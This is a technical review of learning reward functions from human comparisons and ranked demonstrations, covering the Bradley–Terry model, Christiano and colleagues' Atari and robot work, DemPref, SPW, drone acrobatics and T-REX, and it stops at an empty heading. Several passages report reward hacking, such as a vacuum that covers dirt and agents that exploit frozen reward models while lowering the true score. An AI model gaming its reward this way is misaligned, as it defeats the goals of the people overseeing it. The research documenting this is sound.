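# Learning reward functions from ranked behaviour, and augmenting preference data in imitation learning

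## How comparisons of behaviour become a reward function

Preference-based reward learning is a way to train a machine to do a task when nobody can write a formula for doing it well. People, or a program standing in for them, compare pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. An algorithm fits a numerical score to those choices, and a second algorithm trains the machine to score highly. The approach and most of its vocabulary come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error.

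In reinforcement learning, an *agent*, such as a robot's control program, interacts with an *environment*. At each step, the agent takes an *action* and the environment moves from its current *state* to a new one. For a simulated hopping robot, the state is the positions and speeds of its joints, and an action is a set of torques at those joints. A *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, or of states and actions, that the agent passes through. A *segment* is a short contiguous piece of a trajectory. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory or segment. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight, but the examples below ignore this. Training adjusts the policy to maximise its expected return.

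All of this requires someone to supply a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that maximises the approximate reward without doing the task. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a vacuum cleaner that earns reward once its camera shows no dirt, which it can achieve by covering the dirt instead of removing it.

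### Demonstrations, and what they leave open

One way around the problem is to show the task instead of describing it. *Imitation learning* trains a policy from demonstrations. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from each state in a demonstration. It uses no reward and doesn't distinguish the expert's good actions from the clumsy ones, so the resulting policy is usually no better than the demonstrator. *Learning from observation* is a variant of imitation learning in which the learner sees the expert's states but not its actions, as in a video.

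*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses driving as its example, since a driver trades off several aims at once and would struggle to state how much weight each one gets. The advantage over cloning is that a reward function also applies in states the expert never visited. Classic algorithms need a lot of computation, because they have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they update their estimate of the reward, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

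The deeper problem is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. If the reward is zero at every step, every trajectory has a return of zero, so the expert's behaviour is optimal, but so is any other behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which set out the first algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour, and suggested preferring the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) work with the whole set of rewards compatible with several imperfect demonstrators, and that set still includes a constant reward until they impose further conditions.

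More demonstrations of the same kind don't resolve this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited trajectories from an optimal policy leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the policy does not visit. Expert drivers rarely end up in a ditch, for example, so their driving gives little information about how bad that is.

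If trajectory A is better than trajectory B, the reward function has to give A the larger return. A reward of zero everywhere gives both the same return, so a single pair with a clear winner rules it out. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for T-REX, a method for learning from ranked demonstrations. Each further comparison adds another inequality that the reward must satisfy. The theory behind D-REX, the successor to T-REX, starts from these inequalities (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*).

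A single inequality rules out few reward functions. Suppose A shows the robot hopping forward and B shows it standing still, but the robot also happens to lean left in A. A reward for leaning left would then fit the label as well as a reward for moving forward. Ruling it out requires other pairs, such as ones in which the robot that moves farther forward does not lean farther left.

Comparisons also require less skill than demonstrations. Somebody who cannot do a backflip, or operate a robot well enough to make it do one, can still recognise the better of two attempts. Wirth and colleagues point out that a demonstration amounts to an implicit set of comparisons, in which the expert's trajectory is preferred to every other.

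### The Bradley–Terry model

Human judgements are noisy, so treating each comparison as a hard inequality would be brittle. Two people may disagree about the same pair, and then no reward function satisfies both. Most methods instead assume that the better segment wins with a probability that depends on how much better it is. Write R(A) for the sum of predicted rewards over segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over B. Then

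P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The right-hand form, a logistic function, shows that the probability depends only on the difference in returns. Equal returns give a probability of one half, and as the difference grows, the probability approaches 0 or 1 without reaching either. Christiano and colleagues compare the model with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

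Fitting the reward means choosing the function under which the recorded answers were most probable. The standard measure of misfit is the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. Suppose that the current reward function predicts a return of 2 for A and 1 for B:

- The model's probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731.
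- If the person did choose A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313.
- If the person chose B, the model had given that answer a probability of only 0.269, and the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.313.

The all-zero reward gives every answer a probability of one half and a loss of 0.693 per pair. A reward function whose average loss is no lower than this has learned nothing useful from the labels.

Training then adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce the loss. The gradient with respect to the difference in returns has a size of one minus the predicted probability of the recorded answer, which is 0.269 if the person chose A and 0.731, in the opposite direction, if the person chose B. The reward function therefore changes most when it confidently predicted the other answer, which helps if the label is right but does harm if the label is wrong. The gradient is equally large for the predicted reward of every step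 in a segment, because the label applies only to the segment as a whole. The model has to learn which steps deserved the credit from the overlap between many comparisons. When a person has no preference, the usual method counts the answer as half a vote for each segment, which pulls the two predicted returns together.

Noise in a person's choices helps the model infer how much better one behaviour is than another. If a person chooses A over B 73% of the time, the model infers a gap of 1 between their returns; at 88%, the gap is 2. If the person always chooses A, the gap could be anything above zero. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, comparisons with this particular kind of noise reveal the sizes of rewards, while perfect comparisons reveal only their order. When a ranking has no contradictions and a reward function gets every pair right, multiplying all its outputs by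 ten reduces the loss further. The scale therefore depends on details such as when training stops, rather than on the labels.

One objection to the model is that people may not judge a clip by the reward collected inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The scrape reduces the second clip's return, while the crash into the wall would happen after the first clip ends, so a model based on returns predicts a preference for the first. Most people would presumably prefer the second. The paper proposes replacing the return with *regret*, which measures how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best available ones and takes account of where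 the clip starts and ends.

In a grid world with human labels, their regret model predicted people's choices better than the return-based model and led to policies that better matched people's preferences. This is decent evidence against the standard assumption, but it comes from a single simple domain, and the regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Regret is also harder to compute, since it depends on the value of acting optimally from each state. The two models agree when the environment is deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, so the objection applies mostly to short clips and much less to complete attempts. The return-based model remains the usual choice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), for example, which tests reward learning from the judgements of a vision-language model, still uses it for pairs.

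### Adding a constant to every step

Since only the difference in returns matters, some changes to the reward function don't affect any prediction. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the return of a k-step segment by k × c. If both segments have the same length, their returns rise equally, so the difference, the probability and the loss don't change. If the lengths differ, the longer segment gains more. The table continues the example of returns 2 and 1, first with both segments 10 steps long and then with B lasting 12 steps.

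| Added to each step | Returns, 10 and 10 steps | P(A wins) | Returns, 10 and 12 steps | P(A wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 7 and 6 | 0.731 | 7 and 7 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 12 and 11 | 0.731 | 12 and 13 | 0.269 |

Comparing two clips of equal length gives no information about a constant added to the reward at every step, so Christiano and colleagues normalise the learned rewards to an average of zero. Whether this choice does harm depends on the task. If every attempt lasts 1,000 steps, the constant changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

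Adding a constant to the reward at every step can be very harmful if the agent's behaviour decides when the attempt ends. Suppose the true reward for a maze is −1 per step until the exit, so the best policy leaves quickly. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy then never leaves. Comparisons between equal-length stretches of behaviour inside the maze fit both rewards equally well. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that when trajectories of different lengths are possible from a state, preferences based on returns don't always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies.

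When trajectories differ in length, a constant positive reward ranks every longer one above every shorter one. If the better trajectories also happen to be the longer ones, a reward for merely lasting fits the whole ranking. The D-REX paper's claim that strict rankings eliminate constant rewards therefore needs qualifying. Strict rankings always eliminate the all-zero reward, but they are guaranteed to eliminate a non-zero constant only when the trajectories are equally long. In principle, a good mixture of lengths solves this problem. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between all possible fragments, including single steps against empty fragments, determine the reward of every possible step. No experiment collects nearly that much data, and people don't compare clips with empty ones.

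### Fit the reward model, then train the policy

The basic recipe has two steps.

1. **Fit the reward model.** The reward model is usually a neural network that takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs a number. For each labelled pair, the algorithm runs the network on every step of both segments, adds up the outputs, computes the Bradley–Terry probability and the loss, and adjusts the network to lower the loss.
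2. **Run reinforcement learning on it.** The agent acts in the environment, the network's output takes the place of the missing reward, and any standard algorithm improves the policy.

The first step is ordinary classification, in which a model learns to predict which of two segments is preferred. Brown and colleagues stress that this step needs no interaction with the environment, whereas older inverse reinforcement learning methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem within every update. Some systems learn the reward and then train the policy once, using a fixed set of comparisons. Others alternate between the two steps, so that people judge the policy's current behaviour as it improves.

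The network matters because it generalises between examples. In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no combination of state and action occurs twice and rewards must lie between −1 and +1. The labels that fit such data best are simply +1 for every step of each winning trajectory and −1 for every step of each losing one. Xu and colleagues train policies directly on those labels, without a reward model, and report better results than earlier preference-based methods in most of their tests on stored data. Rewards that distinguish between steps of the same trajectory have to come from a network that treats similar states alike and therefore assigns a single reward to a movement that appears in both winning and losing trajectories.

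This approach predates its use with deep networks. Riad Akrour and co-workers learned from preferences over whole trajectories in 2011 and 2012, using hand-designed features. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) ranked the available actions in each state rather than learning a reward. Wirth and colleagues sort this early work by what it learns: a policy directly, a model of which option the expert prefers, or a numerical utility that serves as a reward.

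A person can supply many comparisons at once by ranking several trajectories, because a ranking implicitly compares every pair. A ranking of n trajectories therefore yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In their robot experiments, Brown and colleagues sometimes used sets of 12 trajectories, which yield 66 pairs each, and their largest set had 40, which yields 780.

The 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply all the others, so the 66 pairs are not independent judgements, and one misplaced trajectory corrupts several pairs at once. Sorting 12 trajectories takes at least 29 yes-or-no comparisons in the worst case, because 12 items have about 479 million possible orders and 28 binary answers can distinguish only 268 million. That still gives more than two training pairs per answer. Without a ranking, there are too many possible pairs to label. A set of 1,000 stored segments makes 499,500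 pairs, so methods set a budget and label only a few, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* notes.

### What "sample-efficient" can mean

Papers in this field often describe a method as sample-efficient, and the word covers savings in quite different things:

- *Label efficiency*: fewer human answers, whether choices between two clips or positions in a ranking.
- *Demonstration efficiency*: fewer demonstrations of the task, which may need a skilled person or special equipment.
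- *Interaction efficiency*: fewer environment steps while the policy trains.

The value of each saving depends on the setting. In the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues used, environment steps take only computer time. They estimated that a training run cost about $25 and that 5,000 human labels cost about $36, for roughly five hours of work at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. The same method would have a different bottleneck on a physical robot, because every step takes real time and wears out the joints.

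A gain in one kind of efficiency can also leave the others unchanged or make them worse. T-REX replaces thousands of human answers during training with one ranking made beforehand, but the policy still has to learn by trial and error afterwards. D-REX generates its own ranking by running deliberately degraded policies in the environment, which saves human labels but takes some extra environment steps. A method that creates more preference pairs from existing ones may reduce the number of human answers needed without reducing the number of environment steps.

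## Human comparisons collected during training, alone and with demonstrations

A reward model fitted only to comparisons of an untrained robot's flailing may be badly wrong about walking, so Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. Their 2017 work offered the first evidence that the approach scales to deep networks, including ones that play Atari games from the screen image.

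### The training loop

The system trains the reward model and the policy while it collects human comparisons. It cuts clips of one to two seconds from the policy's trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks one clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair. The reward model keeps training on the recorded answers, and its latest version supplies the policy's rewards.

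People make comparisons most often at the start of training. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons come from the untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then falls to half its initial level after two million frames and to a quarter after six million.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. If the Bradley–Terry model gives an answer a probability of P, the training loss uses 0.9P + 0.05 instead. Every answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, so a single mistaken label can add at most −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 to the loss. Without this change, there is no limit to how much a mistaken label can add.

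Many of the benchmark tasks end an attempt when the robot falls over, which gives the agent a hint about the goal even when it can't see the reward. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden true reward, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons. Removing the endings also makes a constant added to every step's reward harmless.

### Choosing which clips to compare

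A person's answer adds little if the reward model could already predict it. *Active query selection* is meant to choose more informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers, and used their normalised average as the reward. Their system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each model predict the winners, and shows people the pairs on which the predictions vary most. A pair is a good candidate if the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, but probably not if they give it 90%, 88% and 85%.

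The evidence for this version of active selection is weak. Choosing pairs at random gave better results on some tasks, and Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation to what they wanted, an estimate of how valuable each answer would be. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) later found, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, that uncertainty estimates from an ensemble did no better than random selection and slowed down training, so they went back to a single reward model. A plausible explanation is that networks trained on nearly the same answers make the same mistakes, so their disagreement is a poor guide to what they have yet to learn.

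### Human answers, scripted answers and the true reward

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a known reward, which was hidden from the agents that learned from comparisons. Because the reward was known, they could compare learning from people's choices, learning from a scripted teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and ordinary training on the true reward.

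On the robotics tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 scripted answers, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers worked clearly better than scripted ones, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

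The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human answers. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 scripted answers matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on scripted answers reached that level more slowly, and in Breakout and Space Invaders they never reached it. Human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer scripted answers. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

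In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human comparisons outscored the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. The agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the human judges favoured any progress towards overtaking. A scripted teacher can't reproduce this advantage. However, each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results average three to five runs, so small differences between the two mean little.

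The system could also learn tasks for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, given in less than an hour, and a two-legged one learned to run on a single leg from another 800. The researchers gave these answers themselves, and the evidence of success is video rather than a score.

Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered a lot, because a reward model trained only on comparisons from the start of training captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. For the same number of comparisons, clips also worked much better than single frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working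 out what was going on.

The same loss also trains reward models for language models, with people comparing two written answers instead of two clips.

### Adding expert demonstrations

People can only compare behaviour that the policy produces. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an untrained agent almost never scores, so the two clips in most pairs are equally bad. Ibarz and colleagues add that comparisons convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per person per hour. They addressed both problems by starting from demonstrations, which an expert game tester had recorded for nine Atari games.

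The demonstrations first train the policy before the agent has played the game. The agent learns a value for each action, which estimates the reward that will follow, and a loss pushes the value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. The resulting policy plays a little like the expert, so the first clips that people see show more of the game. The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory for the rest of training, and the margin loss keeps pulling the policy towards the expert's choices.

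In some runs, the demonstrations were also used to create preference labels without asking a human. The system paired every clip from the first batch of comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the expert's clip as the winner. A first batch of 500 pairs contains 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels. The system didn't generate more later, when the agent might have become better than the expert.

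The table gives average scores with the full budget of 6,800 scripted answers. The runs in the combined column used the automatic labels, and the last column gives the same algorithm's scores with demonstrations and the game's true reward.

| Game | Expert | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
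| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

A policy trained on demonstrations alone did worse than one trained on demonstrations and preferences in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat the demonstration-only policy in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations made a large difference in the four games that are hardest to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. In Qbert, demonstrations with about 1,100 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. Demonstrations had little effect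 in the other games, except in Enduro, where they made performance worse because the agent could easily outplay the expert but the margin loss kept pushing it towards the expert's actions.

The automatic labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, adding preferences without them seriously hurt performance. Many of these labels are probably wrong by the game's score, since a random 1.7-second clip of expert play often contains no points and should tie with the agent's clip. They may help anyway, because they reward the agent for reaching the places the expert visits on the way to the points. In Breakout, the labels lowered the score. The best strategy in that game is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it, which the expert never did.

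Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The recorded times make this plausible. At the recorded frame rate, the demonstrations took between about 12 minutes (Breakout and Private Eye) and 84 minutes (Qbert), whereas 6,800 answers at 750 an hour take nine hours. But the estimate covers only hours, not the need for an expert player to provide the demonstrations.

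The choice of learning algorithm may matter as much as the labels. With preferences only, the agent trained by Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 system scored zero with 5,500 labels. In Beamrider their agent scored 3,000, against 10,000 for the older system. They had replaced the older system's algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly, with one that learns action values. Comparisons within their study are therefore much more informative than comparisons with earlier work.

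Most of these experiments used the scripted teacher. When contractors labelled the comparisons instead, the results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. About 5–10% of the human labels were mistakes, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also didn't always judge clips by the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points.

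Ibarz and colleagues also tested fixed feedback by freezing the reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found behaviour that earned high reward from the model but lowered the true score. People who are still comparing clips during training can mark down such behaviour when it appears.

To get more out of the same data, Ibarz and colleagues tried training the reward model on unlabelled frames as well, with a semi-supervised method, and asking for comparisons between two demonstration clips. Neither gave much improvement.

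### Demonstrations as a first guess at the reward

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes DemPref, a method for robots that uses a demonstration to narrow down the reward function before asking a person any questions. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, with unknown weights w. All weights start out equally likely. A demonstration with total features Φ multiplies the probability of each w by exp(β w·Φ), where β reflects how good the demonstrator is. The system then generates two trajectories whose comparison should eliminate as much of the remaining probability as possible, asks the person to choose, and updates the distribution. In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions gave as accurate an estimate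 as 30 questions without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a lunar lander and 20 in a robot reaching task. In the reaching task, three demonstrations did worse than one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to their lower quality. In a study where 15 people trained a real robot arm, participants preferred DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions to inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations, although each question took about 45 seconds to generate. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) extends the method and gives a theorem that demonstrations followed by comparisons is the most efficient order.

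This efficiency depends on having a few good features in advance. With only a few weights, the system can track which rewards remain plausible and choose its questions accordingly. This is much harder for a neural network that takes images as input, which may be why active selection helped so little in the Atari experiments.

### Using a demonstration to divide up the credit

The Bradley–Terry loss spreads credit equally over all the steps in a clip, even if one moment decided the person's choice. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ordinary reward model trained on few labels gives almost the same reward to every step of a clip. Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), uses a demonstration to decide which steps should count. It works entirely on stored behaviour:

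1. For each step t of a compared clip, the algorithm finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and records the distance dₜ.
2. It gives the step a weight wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−d/τ), where the sum runs over all steps in the clip. The weights add up to one, and a smaller τ concentrates them on the closest matches.
3. It replaces the clip's return with the weighted sum of predicted rewards, Σ wₜ r(sₜ, aₜ), and fits the reward model as usual.

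If the three steps in a clip are at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the expert and τ = 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label therefore changes the predicted reward of the first step about seven times as strongly as that of the last.

Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with one expert demonstration and 100 or 200 scripted labels. With 200 labels, the average success rate was 69%, compared with 42% for the same reward model without weights. With 100 labels, the averages were 62% and 45%. The gains came mostly from the harder tasks. With 200 labels, success at closing a box rose from 2.0% to 41.2%, and at sweeping an object from 23.2% to 74.8%. The unweighted model already succeeded more than 90% of the time at opening a drawer and pulling a lever. A method for selecting questions by ensemble disagreement averaged 46% with 100 labels and 50% with 200, so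 active selection again gave a much smaller gain than a demonstration.

These averages don't show whether the weights helped or only the extra demonstration did. In another experiment in the paper, raising τ to infinity made the weights uniform, and success rates fell clearly below those of the weighted versions. Pretraining the policy on the same demonstration and then learning from preferences, as Ibarz and colleagues did, averaged only about 42% with 100 labels, slightly below the model that had no demonstration. This doesn't contradict the Atari results, because demonstrations there mainly helped the agent explore, while SPW's agents learn from a fixed dataset and don't explore.

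Gao and colleagues also tried adding labels that rank expert behaviour above stored behaviour, similar to the automatic labels in the Atari study. On the sweeping task, these gave a success rate of 68.0% with 100 real labels, better than SPW's 50.0%, but only 39.2% with 200. Gao and colleagues suspect that the generated labels conflicted with the real ones. The results varied widely between runs, so this is only weak evidence that automatic labels can hurt performance as real ones accumulate.

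The method also worked with 200 human labels on the two tasks where Gao and colleagues tried it, with success rates of 56.4% and 70.0%. A remaining weakness is that it gives little weight to steps that don't resemble the expert's. If a clip lost because the robot dropped the object, the expert may never have done anything similar, and the label then has little effect on the drop's predicted reward. The same can happen to the steps of a successful clip that solves the task in a different way.

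### Drone acrobatics

The most demanding physical test of learning from comparisons alone used drones. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation to fly continuous powerloops (vertical circles), then ran them on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training.

Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), uses disagreement within the ensemble in the loss function as well as for choosing questions. Five reward models predict the reward of each step. The mean and spread of their predictions give each clip an estimated return μ with an uncertainty σ, and the probability that A wins is

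P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is here the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If A's estimated return is 1 higher and both uncertainties are 0.5, this probability is 0.92. With uncertainties of 2, it falls to 0.64. During policy training, the system adds a random bonus that tends to be larger where the models disagree, which encourages the drone to explore. Before each round of reward training, it also resets the model that did worst on the newest answers.

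With 1,000 scripted answers, REC reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained on a hand-written reward, against 55.2% for a standard preference method. Each score is an average over three runs, and the spread is very large (382 ± 81 for REC, 239 ± 158 for the standard method and 432 ± 191 for the hand-written reward). Merk and colleagues credit the new loss and the exploration bonus with the largest individual gains, but their drone results don't support this for the bonus. The loss alone raised the score to 281, adding the bonus lowered it to 154, and adding the resets raised it to 382. Three runs each are too few to tell which component matters.

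A person then made 1,000 comparisons between clips of 1.25 seconds. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew powerloops on the real drone, and another policy trained only on human comparisons flew a vertical figure-eight, which had no hand-written reward. The human-trained policies have no score because the annotator chose which version to fly by watching them.

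The annotator agreed with the hand-written reward on only 60.7% of the pairs without a tie, despite having designed that reward. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward misses qualities people value in a manoeuvre, such as smoothness and timing. That may well be right, but inconsistent answers would also lower the agreement, and clips this short give the annotator little information to judge by. Showing the annotator the same pairs twice would have helped to separate the two explanations. Merk and colleagues leave a study with independent annotators to future work.

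## T-REX: learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) in 2019. It uses a few demonstrations, ranked once before training starts, instead of comparisons made during training.

T-REX can learn from demonstrations that are all poor. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward under which the demonstrator was nearly optimal, so the resulting policy rarely does much better than the demonstrator. T-REX instead infers a reward that explains the ranking. If the better demonstrations of a running robot were also faster, a reward for speed explains the order, and a policy that maximises speed can run faster than any of them. Brown and colleagues call this extrapolation.

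### Thousands of labels from one ranking

The method has three steps:

1. A person ranks the demonstrations, each of which is a sequence of states.
2. The algorithm draws two demonstrations at random, cuts a segment of the same length from each, and records the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as the winner.
3. It repeats this thousands of times, fits a reward model to the labels in the usual way, and trains a policy on that fixed reward with no further human input.

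The reward model takes only a state as input. T-REX can therefore learn from recordings that leave out the demonstrator's actions, but its reward can't penalise an action that doesn't affect the state.

T-REX trains on segments so that the network has enough data. Twelve demonstrations yield only 66 pairs. A 1,000-step trajectory contains 951 segments of 50 steps, so one pair of such trajectories yields about 900,000 pairs of segments. These add no new human judgements, but they give the network many more combinations of states from better and worse attempts.

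The drawback is that a segment inherits its label from the whole trajectory, and the label may be wrong for that segment. Suppose demonstration A earns 30 points in its first third, 30 in its second and none in its last, because the robot falls over. Demonstration B earns 10, 10 and 20. A is better overall, by 60 points to 40. Of the nine ways to pair a third of A with a third of B, the three that use A's fall get the wrong label. Those three labels train the network to reward lying on the ground. The errors can still average out if falls are more common in low-ranked demonstrations, because segments with falls are then labelled worse more often than better.

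On Atari games, random segments caused a more systematic error. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall that is intact at the start of every game. Pairing the opening of a good game with the end of a poor one would teach the network to prefer an intact wall. Brown and colleagues therefore chose pairs in which the segment from the better game never started earlier than the segment from the worse one, and found that this worked better than random pairing. They suggest that it also encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress.

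This rule favours whatever happens late in a game. If the games are equally long and the algorithm draws starting points uniformly, the losing segment starts on average halfway through the possible range and the winning segment three quarters of the way through. A state that merely tends to come late will then look good. Several later methods rely on time order even more heavily. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that measure progress by the time within a successful demonstration. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that this assumes achievement advances with time, which holds for successful demonstrations. Some newer methods also train on clips with repeated or reversed frames, so that the predicted progress can stall or fall.

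### Results on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, which have to move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers saved the agent's policy at 100 points during training, recorded one 1,000-step trajectory from each, and ranked the trajectories by true return. They gave T-REX only the lowest-ranked ones, such as the bottom 9, 12 or 24 for HalfCheetah.

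The reward model was an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different random set of 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments. PPO then trained a new policy on the average of the networks' normalised outputs, plus a standard penalty for large joint torques. The penalty alone didn't make the robots move forward.

The table gives the average distance travelled. The imitation column shows the better result from two methods. Behavioural cloning from observation infers the missing actions and copies them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy to produce behaviour that a classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrator's.

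| Robot and number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | Imitation | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by training time | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 9 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 12 | 45.0 | 23.6 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 24 | 89.9 | 57.1 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, 9 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
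| Hopper, 12 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, 18 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, 40 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

When the demonstrations were ranked by true return, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. The clearest success was Hopper with nine demonstrations, where the policy went four times as far as the best demonstration and nearly as far as a policy trained on the true reward. On HalfCheetah, the nine worst demonstrations showed a robot that crawled, and the T-REX policy crawled similarly but faster. It extrapolated the trend in the data but did not reach the much faster gait that the true reward produces.

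Brown and colleagues checked the reward model directly by comparing its predictions with the true returns of trajectories much better than any demonstration. The two correlated strongly on HalfCheetah and Hopper but less well on Ant, which is consistent with the failure in the last row. There, T-REX had 40 demonstrations, more than in any other setting, but its policy went about an eighth as far as the best of them. A learned reward can fit the ranking without extrapolating correctly beyond the demonstrations. The theory behind D-REX gives conditions under which extrapolation works, and Kim and colleagues constructed datasets on which rewards learned from rankings stay wrong.

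### Results on Atari games

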